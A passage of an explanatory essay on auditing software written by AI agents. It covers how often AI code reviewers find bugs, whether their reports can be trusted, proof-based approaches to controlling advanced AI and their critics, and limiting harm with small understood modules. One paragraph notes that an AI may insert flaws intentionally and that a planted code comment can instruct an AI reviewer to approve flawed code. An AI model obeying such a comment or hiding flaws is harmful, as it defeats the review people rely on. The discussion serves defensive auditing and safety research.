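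The agents were worse at finding bugs that cross module boundaries. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. When Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 800 changes from two very large private projects at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. Fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, which explained about a fifth of the drop. Some agents treated misleading comments in the code as true, much as false beacons mislead people. The agents seldom ran the code, and even the best model did so in only about a tenth of its steps.

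The study reports that people and the best agent together would find 82.1 percent of the bugs. This figure results from how the researchers chose the bugs and doesn't show how well people and AI work together. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in and missed the other half. The combined figure counts all the bugs they caught, plus the 64.2 percent of the missed bugs that the agent found. In a controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but they didn't find more of the serious ones or save any time.

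Other tests give very different results. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), single tools found 20 to 32 percent of the problems in one collection, while the strongest tool found 73 to 77 percent in another. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detection rate from one test applies to the shop. The results are somewhat better for audits aimed mainly at preventing serious harm. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), an agent using the older model GPT-5.2 found 45.8 percent of high-severity defects and 27 percent of medium ones, and Yang and colleagues also found that agents were better at detecting severe bugs.

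*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* also tested AI reviewers on instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three reviewers raised only 1.3, 3.2 and 3.9 percent of the valid concerns that people had raised. They were best at spotting outdated instructions, which they could compare with the code, and missed concerns that depended on developers' unwritten background knowledge. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, because in a project written by agents these files may be the closest thing to a statement of what people wanted.

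### Can auditors rely on an AI's report?

An AI reviewer that finds a bug can often supply an input that triggers it. Anyone can then confirm the bug by running the program on that input, without trusting the reviewer. If the reviewer reports that it found no bugs, the auditors have no such test to run. They still don't understand the program, and they can believe the report only as far as they trust a reviewer they probably don't understand either.

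That trust can be justified if the auditors measure how reliably the reviewer finds faults. They could plant 100 faults in a copy of the shop and have the reviewer look for them. If it finds 70 of these and 35 real ones, they could estimate that the shop has 50 real faults, 15 of them not yet found. This estimate is sound only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. People usually plant small faults in single functions, so the estimate would probably be too low for a system whose worst faults come from interactions between modules.

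A company could also use several reviewers. Two reviewers who each miss 30 percent of faults will together miss only 9 percent if their misses are unrelated, but still 30 percent if they have the same blind spots. *The End of Code Review* recommends using different models for this reason, and warns that a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make itself. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer checked every internal change, although the same Codex model both wrote and reviewed code. Developers reacted positively to more than 80 percent of its reviews, which shows that they found its comments useful but not how many faults it missed.

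Auditors also have to consider deliberate flaws. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an article about the same work, says that AI may introduce severe flaws "whether accidentally or intentionally". Someone who wants to hide a flaw could add a comment instructing an AI reviewer to approve the code, and *The End of Code Review* acknowledges that there is no complete defence against this. A proof checker isn't vulnerable to this attack, because comments don't affect it.

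### Would inspectable programs make advanced AI safe?

Some researchers want to give advanced AI itself this kind of guarantee. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, not written by hand. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using neural networks to discover useful methods, then turning those methods into ordinary programs that come with proofs of safety. Only the programs would be deployed. People would decide on the specification with AI's help. The AI could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker.

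Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a neural network with an ordinary program need not make AI less capable, because a neural network's main advantage is that it can learn. Once it has found a good method, an ordinary program should be able to carry out the same method just as efficiently. People wouldn't need to read that program. It has to be an ordinary program mainly because they expect the inside of a neural network to be too messy for a proof.

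Dalrymple and colleagues' approach has three parts: a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification within that model. The AI doesn't have to be an ordinary program, and it can remain impossible to interpret. If the verifier checks a formal proof, people need to understand the verifier, which can be a few hundred lines long, but they "need not understand the system or proof". Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to understand and audit the world model.

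Such a proof would avoid the problem with sampling, because it would cover every module and every combination of modules. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, which a powerful AI might find. This is a good argument for wanting proofs, but a proof can exist and still be far too long for anyone to find, so some safe systems may never have a usable one. It also leaves open how to choose the right property.

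Critics focus on the connection between proofs and the world. The 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. According to one analysis the essay cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

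Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and show how to allow for it. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is 99 percent after ten steps but only 37 percent after a thousand, though the true probability could be much higher.

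In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. Written assumptions are easier to check, but a world model could contain thousands, and auditors would have the same trouble reading them as reading the code.

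The dispute is partly about how much people want to prove. One reader objected that *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* attacks claims that Dalrymple and colleagues don't make. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA-making machine that provably can't produce certain pathogens. Proving that is much easier than proving that a DNA sequence can never harm anyone. In another discussion of the paper, Omohundro says that engineers should design systems that they can verify, and that the aim is to protect computers and other infrastructure from attack. A critic agrees that this could work for a program's own security, but sees no way to specify that the program will never harm anything else, because its ordinary, permitted requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet.

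*Formal Verification is Overrated* also casts doubt on turning neural networks into programs, arguing that explicit software is unlikely to match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Even if it could, a program with the abilities of a large language model would have to contain a vast amount of knowledge in some form. It might have many millions of lines, each readable, and leave people in much the same position as the shop's auditors. But a machine might be able to prove more about such a program than about a neural network.

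Since 2023, AI has made it much easier to write proofs, which Tegmark and Omohundro had considered one of the two hardest steps. In response, the British programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for specifications and proofs, according to Ammann. It also dropped its focus on an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind systems that verify its actions, because a timely agreement had become less likely. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme wants tools that show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions. An AI may have to help find these, and Ammann says it is still unclear how much this help depends on the AI being reliable.

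### Does somebody have to understand what is deployed?

Most companies will have to decide what to do with their code long before they can prove everything important about it. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) argues that people don't have to read every line, but that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it. In this view, how quickly a company can stop reading its code depends on what it costs to check unread code and to undo failures that the checks miss. Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool, had given the opposite advice two years earlier.

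This is a sensible way to decide where to spend people's time. If an agent gives a button the wrong colour, someone can correct it in a minute, but if it leaks customers' passwords, no repair to the code will make them secret again. To estimate the harm a failure could do, however, the company has to know what else a piece of code can affect, so it needs the same account of dependencies as the auditors.

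Osmani also reports figures from Anthropic, where an AI reviews nearly every change. Engineers mark less than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect. Looking back at past incidents on its Claude website, Anthropic found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This is much lower than the 71.9 percent in Yang and colleagues' test, probably because these bugs had already escaped other checks. It is also closer to what an auditor wants to know, since a reviewer can be right in almost everything it reports and still miss most of the bugs that matter.

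Giving every decision an owner makes clear who must answer for a failure, but the owner may not know enough to prevent one. Osmani mentions an engineer who, two weeks into a new job, described spending the day pressing Enter on code nobody read. That engineer could formally own every decision to accept that code. *The End of Code Review* argues that compulsory human review of AI-written code tends to become a formality like this. It proposes reserving human review for high-risk changes, new designs and cases where the law requires a named person to be responsible.

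Others think that someone must understand whatever a company deploys. Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-made change. The best reason is that people who understand a system can deal with situations nobody planned for, whereas tests and proofs check only what someone has already thought to ask about. A person who understands `serial_to_date`, for example, may notice the problem with times of day before anyone has written a test for it.

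An AI might notice it too, and could often repair the function faster than a person. Someone still has to decide whether the repair does what the company wants, but that may require understanding the requirement more than the code. Researchers could test how much it helps to understand the code by giving the same unfamiliar failures and the same AI tools to teams that had studied a system and teams that had only its specification. They could then compare how much damage each team prevented.

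Until there is evidence of that kind, it seems reasonable to insist on human understanding where it can limit the harm from code nobody understands. The shop could send every card payment through one module of 100 lines that refuses charges above £200 and allows no more than 50 a minute. Whatever the other 999,900 lines do, the shop can't take more than £10,000 a minute from its customers. If someone can stop payments within ten minutes, wrong charges can't exceed £100,000. One person can understand that module completely, and the auditors can check it in an afternoon. They would also have to confirm that no other part of the shop can reach the card company, and find a separate way to protect the passwords.
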